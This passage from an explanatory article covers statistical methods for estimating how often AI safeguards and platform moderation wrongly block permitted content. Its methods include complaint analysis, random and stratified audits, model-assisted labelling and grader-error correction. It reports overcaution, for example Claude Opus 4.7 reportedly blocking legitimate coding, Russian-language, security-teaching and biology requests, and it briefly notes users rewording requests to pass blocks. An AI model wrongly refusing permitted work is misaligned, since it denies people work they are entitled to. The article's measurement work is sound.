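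The same calculation works for any company that publishes both numbers. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. If the reinstatements were correct, at least 4.8% of the removals were wrongful. The removals were about 0.5% of all uploads, so the false positive rate was at least about 0.024%, or one permitted video in 4,200. Anthropic's ban figures don't give a minimum false positive rate without the number of users who broke no rules.

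### The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Most refusals never reach an appeal, so a developer often has only a count of complaints about them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Programmers soon complained that its safeguards blocked harmless work. On GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, complaints that Claude Code had wrongly cited the usage policy rose from a few a month to more than 30 that April. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* dates the start of the rise to October 2025, well before the new model's release.

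If all the complaints are justified, their number is the product of three quantities:

complaints = users × wrongful blocks per user × chance of reporting a wrongful block

A rise from 3 complaints to 30 is too large to be chance, but it does not mean that wrongful blocks became ten times as common. Complaints would also rise tenfold if the number of users doubled, each user met twice as many wrongful blocks, and each wrongful block was two and a half times as likely to be reported.

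The new model may have attracted users, and existing users may have given it longer tasks. Anthropic promoted Opus 4.7 for complex, long-running work, which would give the safeguard more text to react to in each session. People may have learned from press coverage that a block they had blamed on their own wording could be a fault in the safeguard. Those who found a complaint that matched their experience may have added their own, and someone who wants weaker safeguards can imitate an honest report.

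Programmers also had other reasons to visit the page where they report faults. That spring, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code had become worse and found three problems, which it had fixed by 20 April. One was a decision on 4 March to make the model reason less by default, which Anthropic reversed on 7 April after users objected. The complaints led Anthropic to real faults, but they may also have made people more likely to report later problems.

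Repeated reports from one person can also inflate the count. Two posts on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* and *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, appear to come from the same person, since they share the same technical details and the same sarcastic description of the expected behaviour.

A reply to one of those posts is better evidence that wrongful blocks had increased. Its writer, apparently a member of Cursor's staff, said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and that many users were seeing false positives on legitimate code. Cursor passes requests from many customers to Anthropic, so its staff can see more than a single blocked user can. The reply included no numbers, so it doesn't show how large the increase was.

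The content of the complaints was more useful than their number. SC Media mentions prompts in Russian, teaching materials for cybersecurity, and computational structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. Some users also said that Claude did not recognise their approved exemptions for security work when they used the API. Engineers can test each of these reports directly. The Cursor user's claim that every request failed is also useful. A calculator is unlikely to trigger a safeguard, so the cause may have been something Cursor sent with each request.

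### Finding clusters without a denominator

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send them *spontaneous reports* of suspected side effects. Regulators do not know how many people had the same reaction but did not report it, and often do not know how many took the drug, so they cannot calculate how common a side effect is. Instead, they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

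The *reporting odds ratio* measures this. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 1,000 complaints about a coding assistant, 30 of them about blocks, and sorts the complaints by prompt language.

| | Russian prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about blocks | 6 | 24 |
| Complaints about other faults | 20 | 950 |

Complaints about blocks involve Russian prompts in a ratio of 6 to 24, or 0.25. For other faults the ratio is 20 to 950, or about 0.021. Dividing one by the other gives the reporting odds ratio:

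(6 ÷ 24) ÷ (20 ÷ 950) = (6 × 950) ÷ (24 × 20) ≈ 11.9

A ratio of 1 would mean that Russian prompts were no more common in complaints about blocks than in other complaints. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a confidence interval from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is the square root of 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/20 + 1/950, or 0.51. The 95% interval runs from about 4.4 to 32. A common screening rule in drug safety requires at least three reports and a lower limit above 1, and this cluster easily meets both conditions.

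The comparison removes some of the problems that make raw counts misleading. If there are few Russian-speaking users, or they seldom report anything, both numbers in the first column shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. If press coverage triples complaints about blocks in every language, the top row becomes 18 and 72, and the ratio is still 11.9. If other faults are equally common in both groups and nothing else affects who reports what, the ratio estimates how many times more often a Russian-speaking user encounters a wrongful block.

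Publicity that reaches only one group would still distort the ratio. A popular post on a Russian-language forum could prompt several complaints about blocks without affecting complaints about anything else. Duplicate complaints also affect the ratio when the counts are small. If four of the six Russian complaints came from one person, counting that person once would leave three, and the ratio would fall to 5.9, with an interval from about 1.7 to 21.

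The ratio also doesn't show whether the blocks were wrong. If more of the Russian prompts asked for forbidden things, rightly blocked users could produce the same cluster. And a safeguard that wrongly blocked every group equally often would produce a ratio of 1 for each, however many mistakes it made. A developer who screens hundreds of categories will also find a few clusters by chance, so a high ratio is a reason to investigate the safeguard, not to loosen it.

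To investigate the Russian prompts, the developer could write several hundred harmless requests, send each in English and in Russian, and compare how often the safeguard reacts. It could test the security complaints with published course materials that its policy allows. Checking the exemptions requires no statistics, because an engineer can send a request through the API from an approved account and see whether the safeguard recognises the account.

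## Measuring wrongful blocks by random audit

Complaints and appeals can help engineers find particular faults, but they don't reveal the total number of wrongful blocks. A developer can estimate that number with a *random audit*, in which reviewers take a random sample of all blocks, including those no user objected to, and judge whether each one was right.

Every block must have a known, nonzero chance of review that does not depend on whether anyone complained. The chance may vary for other reasons, such as a conversation's risk score. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, explains that unequal chances still allow valid estimates if the analyst knows them and corrects for them. If they are unknown, the sample's average is biased. If a developer reviews only appealed blocks, the others have no chance of review, and no correction can make up for that.

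### Auditing the blocks

In the invented example, the chatbot ended 8,000 conversations, 400 of them wrongly. Suppose the developer draws 400 of the 8,000 at random, and reviewers who make no mistakes find that 20 were wrong. The estimated wrongful-block share *p* is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. With *n* audited blocks, the 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.05 ± 1.96 · √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.05 ± 0.021

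The interval runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%, which means between 230 and 570 wrongful endings. The false positive rate is that count divided by the number of permitted conversations. The developer doesn't know this number exactly, but abuse is so rare that the developer can use the total of 10,000,000 conversations instead, which gives a rate between 0.0023% and 0.0057%.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many blocks the reviewers read. An audit of 400 blocks would be about as precise if the chatbot ended 800,000 conversations instead of 8,000. The developer would have to audit four times as many blocks to halve the width. The 1,560 complaints in the first row of the complaint table outnumber the audited blocks almost four to one, but the estimate from them is 2.6% instead of 5%.

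Missing records can bring selection bias back. Suppose users have deleted 40 of the 400 conversations, and reviewers find 18 errors in the other 360. The error rate is still 5% among the conversations they can read, but in the full sample it could be from 4.5%, if none of the deleted conversations had an error, to 14.5%, if all of them did. The developer should report how many records were missing and not replace them with conversations that happen to be available.

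If the reviewers find no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the safeguard certainly made no mistakes. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. If a share *p* of blocks is wrongful, the chance of finding none among *n* audited blocks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with finding no errors. After 400 blocks without an error, the upper limit is 0.75%, or 60 wrongful endings among the 8,000.

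An audit of 400 blocks might include only 20 that involved Russian prompts. Even if all 20 were correct, up to about 14% of all blocks on Russian prompts could still be wrongful (the rule of three, 3/*n*, gives 15%). A developer worried about wrongly blocking Russian speakers or biologists should draw extra blocks from that group and give them less weight in the overall estimate.

### Why misses are harder to find

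The chatbot also failed to end 2,400 abusive conversations among the 9,992,000 it left alone. A random sample of 10,000 from those 9,992,000 would contain two or three misses on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. If reviewers found two, the estimate would be about 2,000 misses, with an interval from roughly 240 to 7,200. The developer could not tell from this result whether the safeguard catches most abuse or about half of it.

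Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, set the more useful target of coming within 20% of the true value with 95% probability. Meeting it takes about 1,800 audited blocks for the wrongful-block share in the example and about 400,000 conversations for the misses. Reviewers would spend most of their time reading harmless chats.

A developer can save much of this effort with *stratified sampling*. It uses a classifier to sort conversations by risk, then audits a larger share of the risky ones. The developer then corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, using selection chances that it set itself and therefore knows. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*:

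estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over all the misses found

Here *πᵢ* is the chance that the audit selects conversation *i*. A miss that had a one-in-six chance of selection counts as six misses. In the table below, the developer divides the same 10,000 reviews among three risk groups.

| Risk score | Conversations not ended | Audited | Misses found | Weight of each | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
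| High | 12,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| Medium | 180,000 | 3,000 | 9 | 60 | 540 |
| Low | 9,800,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,960 | 0 |
| Total | 9,992,000 | 10,000 | 309 | | 2,340 |

Without the weights, 309 misses in 10,000 conversations would give an estimate of about 309,000 misses overall. With the weights, the estimate is close to the true 2,400. If the low-risk group contains the other 60 misses, the standard error of this design is about 400, compared with about 1,550 for a simple sample of the same size. A simple sample would need roughly 150,000 conversations to reach the same standard error.

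The low-risk group remains a weak point. The audit has only a 3% chance of selecting one of the group's 60 misses, but if it did, that single conversation would raise the estimate by 1,960. The method is right on average because these rare jumps make up for the many audits that find no misses in the group. When an audit finds none, the usual formula treats the group as adding no uncertainty. By the rule of three, the group could still hold up to 5,880 misses, more than twice the estimate for all three groups together. Bringing that limit below 600 would take 49,000 reviews in the low-risk group alone. Stratified sampling is therefore efficient for counting abuse that a classifier rates as somewhat risky, but much less so for abuse it rates as low-risk.

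Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the audit less efficient but does not bias it, because people make the final judgments. They tested the method on 1.7 million online comments, with a simple keyword filter standing in for the safeguard. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many human labels as simple random sampling to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed, while the worst versions saved no labels.

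Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does without separate groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it samples posts every day, giving each one a selection weight:

w = C · (s^γ + ε)

*C* is the number of times people saw the post, *s* is its risk score, and *γ* sets how strongly the score influences selection. The small constant *ε* gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples selected this way contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

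Relying too heavily on the score widens the confidence interval. In a simulation, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues also simulated a classifier that had become much worse at recognising violations. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%. This is valuable for a safeguard whose users keep changing their tactics, because an outdated classifier widens the interval instead of producing a false improvement.

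### Using cheap labels from a model

A language model can judge every block for much less than people can, but it will make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such labels without trusting them. The developer averages the model's labels over the many cases that nobody has reviewed, then subtracts the model's average error, which it measures on the cases that people have reviewed:

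estimate = average of f over the N unreviewed cases − average of (f − Y) over the n reviewed cases

Here *f* is 1 if the model labels a block wrongful and 0 if not, and *Y* is the reviewer's verdict on the same scale. Suppose the model labels 6% of the 7,600 unaudited endings wrongful. It also labels 6% of the 400 audited endings wrongful, or 24, while the reviewers find 20. The model therefore overstates the share by one percentage point, and the estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%.

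The interval can be narrower than one based on the reviewers' verdicts alone. Its half-width is 1.96 · √(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N), so it depends mainly on how often the model and the reviewers disagree. If the 24 blocks the model flags as wrongful include 18 of the 20 real errors and six correct blocks, the model and the reviewers disagree on eight blocks, and the interval runs from about 3.5% to 6.5% instead of 2.9% to 7.1%.

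Suppose a worse model flags 12% of the blocks as wrongful in both groups. In the audited group, it flags the same 18 real errors plus 30 correct blocks. The estimate is still 5%, but the interval widens to between 2.2% and 7.8%, so the developer would have done better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this weakness with a version of the method that adapts to the quality of the predictions.

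Both versions need reviewers to judge a random sample of the same kind of cases. If the developer measured the model's errors only on appealed blocks, it would subtract the wrong correction, because the model may be better or worse at judging blocks that nobody appealed.

### When reviewers check mostly blocked cases

Developers have good reasons to check blocks more often than other conversations, since there are fewer blocks and a user may be waiting for a decision. But if they calculate a safeguard's error rates from the checked cases alone, the estimates will have *verification bias*. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this problem for medical tests in 1983. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for patients who test positive than for those who test negative, so they rarely find the cases the test missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is.

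Suppose reviewers check all 8,000 ended conversations and a random 1% of the rest. They find that 7,600 conversations were rightly ended and 400 wrongly, and that 24 in the 1% sample should have been ended but weren't.

| | From the checked cases alone | After correction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abusive conversations ended | 99.7% | 76% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

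The uncorrected figures greatly overstate the safeguard's ability to catch abuse, and they overstate its chance of blocking a harmless conversation a hundredfold. The correction counts each checked conversation from the 1% sample a hundred times, which turns the 24 misses into 2,400. Begg and Greenes' method makes the same correction for medical tests. It works when the chance of a check depends only on the test's result and other recorded facts. If reviewers instead choose conversations that seem odd to them, nobody knows how much weight to give each one.

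### What a block hides

An audit can establish whether a block followed the rules, provided the record contains the relevant facts. When Claude ends a chat, reviewers can read the insults and count the attempts to redirect the user. But some rules depend on a person's purpose or on what happens later. Anthropic's Usage Policy permits security testing with the owner's authority, and a refused request for an exploit may not show whether the user had that authority. If Claude had answered, the next few messages might have shown it.

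This is the *selective-labels problem*, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome needed to judge it. Bail is a standard example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A safeguard that learns only from the cases it let through has the same gap in its training data. Leipus warns that the resulting feedback loop can distort both later training and estimates of the system's performance. Reviewing more blocks does not help, because the records don't contain the missing outcomes.

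One direct solution, used in fraud detection, is to let some suspicious cases through at random. Suppose a payment company would block 10,000 card payments a month. It instead approves a random 2% of them, or 200, and waits to see how many the cardholders dispute. If 130 go undisputed, about 65% of its blocks are probably wrongful, with a 95% interval from 58% to 72%. The other 70 payments are fraudulent, and the company can refund them. It can reduce these losses by letting through fewer of the riskiest payments and weighting the results, as in a stratified audit.

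The same experiment is unacceptable when one mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm, especially to people who have not agreed to the risk. Estimating the false positive rate does not justify giving instructions to a random 2% of would-be weapon makers, or withholding a safeguard from a random 2% of suicidal users. An experiment on refusals of less dangerous requests, such as those for violent fiction, would be much easier to defend.

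Let-through experiments also reward persistence. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, a person who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can make the random choice once per account instead of once per request, though this only helps if new accounts are hard to get.

Developers can avoid these risks by running a classifier *silently*. The classifier records which real conversations it would have blocked but takes no action, unlike Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard, which changed users' answers. Suppose a new classifier flags 9,000 conversations, and the existing safeguard ends 7,000 of them. The other 2,000 continue as usual, so reviewers can see whether they turned out to be harmful.

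The silent test exposes nobody to new danger, but only a let-through experiment could show what would have happened if the existing safeguard had not ended the 7,000 conversations. The silent test also does not show how people would respond to being blocked, for example by rewording a request until it passes. If the new classifier is already known to catch serious harm, every further week of silent testing leaves people without its protection.

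When a model refuses a request, the developer can have it answer in an isolated system and let reviewers read the answer without releasing it. The reviewers would learn whether the answer contained dangerous details, but not what the user would have done with them. For the most dangerous subjects, even storing such answers is a risk.

### Learning who complains

Once a developer has an audit, its complaints become much more informative, because it can work out how often each group complains. In the first row of the complaint table, the chatbot received 40 complaints from wrongly blocked users and 1,520 from rightly blocked ones. Suppose reviewers have read all of these, and the audit estimates that 400 of the 8,000 blocks were wrongful. Then:

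a1 = 40 ÷ 400 = 10%

a0 = 1,520 ÷ 7,600 = 20%

The uncertainty in the audit also makes *a1* uncertain. If the true number of wrongful blocks is between 230 and 570, *a1* is between about 7% and 17%, while *a0* stays close to 20%. Reading all the complaints makes the estimate of *a1* much more precise. In the audit alone, only about two of the 20 wrongly blocked users would have complained, which is compatible with any complaint rate from about 1% to 32%.

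With these rates, the developer can interpret complaints between audits. Suppose justified complaints rise from 40 to 60 the next month. If wrongly blocked users still complain 10% of the time, there were about 600 wrongful blocks, with a range of roughly 340 to 860. But press coverage could also have encouraged more people to complain. A new audit would distinguish between the two explanations. If it found 400 wrongful blocks again, the complaint rate *a1* had risen to 15% and the safeguard had not become worse. Audits before and after the release of Claude Opus 4.7 could have distinguished between the same explanations for the tenfold rise in complaints on GitHub.

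The method also makes organised campaigns less effective. In the campaign described earlier, the justified share of complaints fell from 51% to under 10%, but the number of justified complaints stayed at 160. Dividing 160 by an *a1* of 40% gives 400 wrongful blocks both before and after the campaign, as long as reviewers can still tell justified complaints from unjustified ones.

### Adversaries who flood the pool

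Adversarial users cannot influence which blocks a random audit selects by complaining, but they can add blocks to the pool it draws from. Suppose a chatbot has ended 8,000 conversations, 400 of them wrongly. Some people then use software to start 72,000 openly abusive conversations, and the chatbot ends them all. The wrongful share of blocks falls from 5% to 0.5%, so the safeguard would look much more accurate, even though ordinary users are as likely as before to lose a harmless chat.

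A developer can notice this by multiplying the share by the number of blocks, which still gives 400 wrongful blocks. But an audit of 400 blocks would now find only about two errors, and the estimate could range from about 50 to 1,400. The flood has made wrongful blocks hard to find among the rightful ones, much as misses are hard to find among harmless conversations.

Attackers who want a weaker safeguard could do the reverse by starting 600 harmless conversations worded to resemble abuse. If the chatbot ended all of them, there would be 1,000 wrongful blocks among 8,600, or 11.6%. Honest reviewers would correctly mark all 600 as mistakes. The audit would describe the traffic accurately, but most of the errors would have affected only the attackers.

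Sampling by account limits both attacks. The developer draws blocked accounts at random, then one block from each. Suppose the 600 staged conversations come from 20 accounts, while each of the other 8,000 blocks comes from a different account. The expected share of wrongful blocks is then (400 + 20) ÷ 8,020, or 5.2%, instead of 11.6%. To have more influence, the attackers would need more accounts. The developer can make accounts harder to create by requiring a phone number or payment, and can report results separately for new and established accounts.

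Weighting each account equally can understate how many blocks are wrongful when the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, because a biologist who has had eight wrongful blocks counts no more than someone who has had one. A careful developer would publish both the share of blocks that were wrongful and the share of accounts that had at least one wrongful block. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar second measure for Pinterest, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post, but leave the full method to future work.

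Reading several blocks from each account gives less information than reading the same number from different accounts, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of blocks read per account and *ρ* measures how similar blocks from the same account are. With 50 accounts, eight blocks from each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 400 blocks give only as much information as about 89 independent ones. The interval around an estimated wrongful-block rate of 5% would then run from about 0.5% to 9.5%.

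Attackers should also be unable to predict which blocks will be audited. If the developer always audited the first 400 blocks of the month, anyone who knew this could stage conversations on the first day. Drawing the sample at random after the blocks have occurred prevents this, and also keeps employees from taking more care with cases they expect to be audited.

### What platforms and AI companies publish

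Social media companies have used random samples for years, mainly to measure the harmful content that people still see. Facebook (2019) calls this measure *prevalence* and compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. This doesn't give every account equal weight, but it suits the purpose because a harmful post that nobody sees does little damage. Prevalence also includes views of posts that the company later removed, so it covers more than the harmful posts that moderation missed.

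YouTube samples views to estimate its violative view rate. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes the process. YouTube sorts views into five groups by the video's classifier score, with one group for videos that have no score yet. Reviewers judge thousands of views a day, and YouTube adjusts each group's sample size based on the violations found over the previous 90 days.

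In Barnett's hypothetical example, the lowest-risk group has 80% of views but gets 52.5% of a daily sample of 4,000, while the highest-risk group has 1% of views and gets 6.4%. When the true rate is 0.2%, the standard error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample. Splitting the scored views into eight groups instead of four would reduce it only to 0.052.

Measures of the prevalence of violating content don't count wrongful removals, so a platform could lower its prevalence by removing far too much. In 2025 Meta also began publishing an estimate of the share of posts it acted against that had broken its rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company bases this estimate on a sample of those posts. Two people may label a post, and a third settles disagreements. The measure covers most of Meta's enforcement of its content rules, but not yet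 all of it.

| Measure | What the company samples | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prevalence | Views | Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 |
| YouTube's violative view rate | Views | 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 |
| Meta's precision | Posts it acted against | About 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026 |

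The Meta results come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and the YouTube ones from Google's *Transparency Report*. Meta's precision figures imply that about 9% of its actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrongful. When Meta first released such figures, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of content and roughly a tenth of those removals were mistakes. But people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of items.

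Counts of mistakes are less informative than error rates. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports Meta's claim that it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by early 2025, but says the company did not explain how it calculated this. Social Media Today points out that a platform that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. If removals and mistakes both fall by half, precision stays the same, and only a measure of misses would show whether the platform was leaving up more violating content.

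Changes in method can also look like changes in behaviour. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after it tightened its gambling rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A company that compares two audits therefore needs to judge both samples by the same rules, which may mean reviewing some of the older cases again.

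Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems, although it exempts most small companies. It does not define accuracy, which Wei and colleagues consider a serious gap. The keyword filter in their study classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. The chatbot in the invented example judges 99.97% of conversations correctly, but a chatbot that never ended any would still judge 99.9% correctly. Wei and colleagues argue that companies should report precision and *recall*, the share of violations that a system catches.

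The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template that companies now have to use, with a section for these indicators. They began collecting data for it in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The template does not guarantee that companies measure the indicators the same way. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes TikTok's 97.6% as the share of automated decisions "later confirmed as accurate". That could mean that a random audit confirmed them, or only that nobody had overturned them on appeal, which would make the figure a reversal rate in another form.

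The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right* that the auditors must justify their sample sizes and sampling methods. The auditors have an advantage over outside researchers, who usually see only what remains online after moderation. Those researchers can look for posts that moderation missed, but they can't count the posts it wrongly removed. Outsiders have even less access to private chats with an AI system, because they can see neither the blocked conversations nor the rest.

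AI companies disclose less about wrongful blocks than Meta does about wrongful removals. They often report in their system cards how many harmless test prompts a new model refuses, but the developer chooses those prompts, so they are not a random sample of what people ask. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, but that figure doesn't show how often the safeguard would be wrong. Among the examples so far, the closest to an audit is the rate of wrongful refusals that Nie and colleagues tracked on Meta's user traffic, although an automated judge produced it.

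Anthropic's published totals for the first half of 2026 imply that at least about 0.37% of its bans were wrongful, but they give no useful upper limit. To narrow that range, the company could have people review a random sample of 2,000 of its 11.4 million bans. If 5% of the sample turned out to be wrongful, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The audit would add one review for every 199 appeals the company received in those six months.

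## Judging the audited cases and acting on the result

The audit calculations assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Meta says its reviewers sometimes label violating posts in its samples as permitted, or the reverse, though it thinks this rarely affects its precision figure. Such mistakes matter most when a safeguard is usually right, because reviewers then see many correct blocks that they could mislabel and few wrongful ones.

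### Blind graders and written criteria

A *grader* is the person or model that judges whether an audited block was right. Graders should work *blind*, without knowing whether the user complained or what the safeguard did. If the audit contained only blocks, graders would know what the safeguard did, so the developer should mix in conversations that it did not block and hide every notice of a block. For an ended chat, graders would read up to the point where it ended and say whether the rules called for ending it there.

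People tend to adopt a verdict they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and often took the suggestions. The model appeared significantly more accurate when scored against their labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided. A safeguard would also appear more accurate than it is if its graders could see its verdicts.

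Medical trials suggest that blinding matters most when a verdict requires judgment, as deciding whether a conversation is abusive usually does. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, found no overall difference between blinded and unblinded assessors when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, one analysis found that odds ratios were about 36% lower with unblinded assessors, which made treatments look more effective. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reports similar results but rates most of the evidence as low-certainty.

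Hiding the user's complaint from graders is harder to justify, because it may contain facts that expose a mistake. But users who didn't complain have supplied no such facts, so graders who read complaints would judge the two groups on different evidence. A developer can have graders record a blind verdict on every case, then show them any complaint and have them record a second verdict. The developer would use only the blind verdicts to estimate the share of blocks that were wrongful, and the second verdicts to decide whether to restore someone's account.

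Graders also need written criteria, fixed before they see the cases. The criteria should specify which rules apply, in which version, and what to assume when a user's purpose is unclear. They should also allow the answer "cannot tell", since a refused request for an exploit may not show whether the user owned the server. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* lists two kinds of error that a right-or-wrong verdict can hide. In the first, a reviewer takes the wrong action against a real violation, such as ending a chat when the rules called for a warning. In the second, the decision is correct on the information available, but a technical fault produces the wrong result, as when a system does not recognise a security tester's approved exemption.

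### How much graders agree

If two graders judge each case independently, the developer can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when almost all blocks are rightful. Suppose two graders each call 30 of 400 blocks wrongful, but only 15 of these are the same blocks. They agree on 370 cases, or 92.5%. Two people who each picked 30 blocks at random would agree on about 86%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

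kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.925 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) ≈ 0.46

The graders have therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

Measuring agreement separately for each criterion can show which one needs rewriting. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) demonstrates this on invented data for three reviewers, using a version of kappa for more than two people. Kappa was 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another, so the second question was probably unclear.

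When two graders disagree, a third can settle the matter, as at Meta. If three graders each caught 90% of wrongful blocks, mislabelled 3% of rightful ones and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 97% and mislabel 0.3%. In practice, graders often get the same difficult cases wrong. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three human reviewers with a single reviewer, checking both against experts' verdicts. The majority caught about three percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged one to two points fewer harmless items.

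The developer should also publish how many cases were in dispute. Suppose graders agree that 14 of 400 blocks were wrongful and 374 were rightful, but disagree about the other 12. Between 3.5% and 6.5% of the sampled blocks were wrongful, depending on how the 12 are resolved. A tiebreaker would produce a single figure, but the disagreement might mean the rules are ambiguous.

### Correcting for grader error

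Even a small rate of grading mistakes can inflate the estimate. Let *p* be the true wrongful-block share, *c* the share of wrongful blocks that graders catch, and *m* the share of rightful blocks that they mislabel as wrongful. The share they call wrongful is:

observed share = c·p + m·(1 − p)

If *p* is 5%, *c* is 90% and *m* is 3%, the observed share is 0.045 + 0.0285, or 7.35%. Among the 8,000 ended conversations in the invented example, graders would call 588 endings wrongful, when the true number is 400. Of those 588, 360 would be wrongful and 228 would be rightful endings that the graders had mislabelled.

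Solving the equation for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed share − m) / (c − m) = (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05

The answer depends much more on *m* than on *c*. In each row below, graders call 7.35% of blocks wrongful.

| Wrongful blocks caught (c) | Rightful blocks mislabelled (m) | Corrected wrongful-block share |
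|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 3% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 3% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8% | −0.8% |

The last result is impossible. Graders who mislabelled 8% of rightful blocks would have called more than 7.35% of all blocks wrongful, so at least one of the assumed rates does not fit the audit. Such false flags distort the measured rate more when true cases are rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that if only 0.1% of views involve a violation, a labeller that wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless views will roughly double the measured rate. Pinterest therefore writes the instructions for the model that labels its samples mainly to avoid false flags.

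To estimate *c* and *m*, a developer can have experts decide a set of cases, then see how ordinary graders judge the same cases. TSPA describes mixing cases with known answers into the graders' normal work so that they don't notice the test. These cases must look like the rest of the work, and old cases may not resemble what graders see now.

Uncertainty about the graders widens the confidence interval. With perfect graders, an audit of 400 blocks gave an interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. If the developer instead estimates *c* from 100 wrongful blocks and *m* from 400 rightful ones, the corrected interval runs from about 1.5% to 8.5%. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from estimating *m*, so testing graders on more wrongful blocks would hardly narrow the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for AI graders.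 The developer first checks a few cases of each kind, then uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining expert labels between the two kinds.

A small validation set can leave a corrected estimate very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the test's false positive rate was based on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

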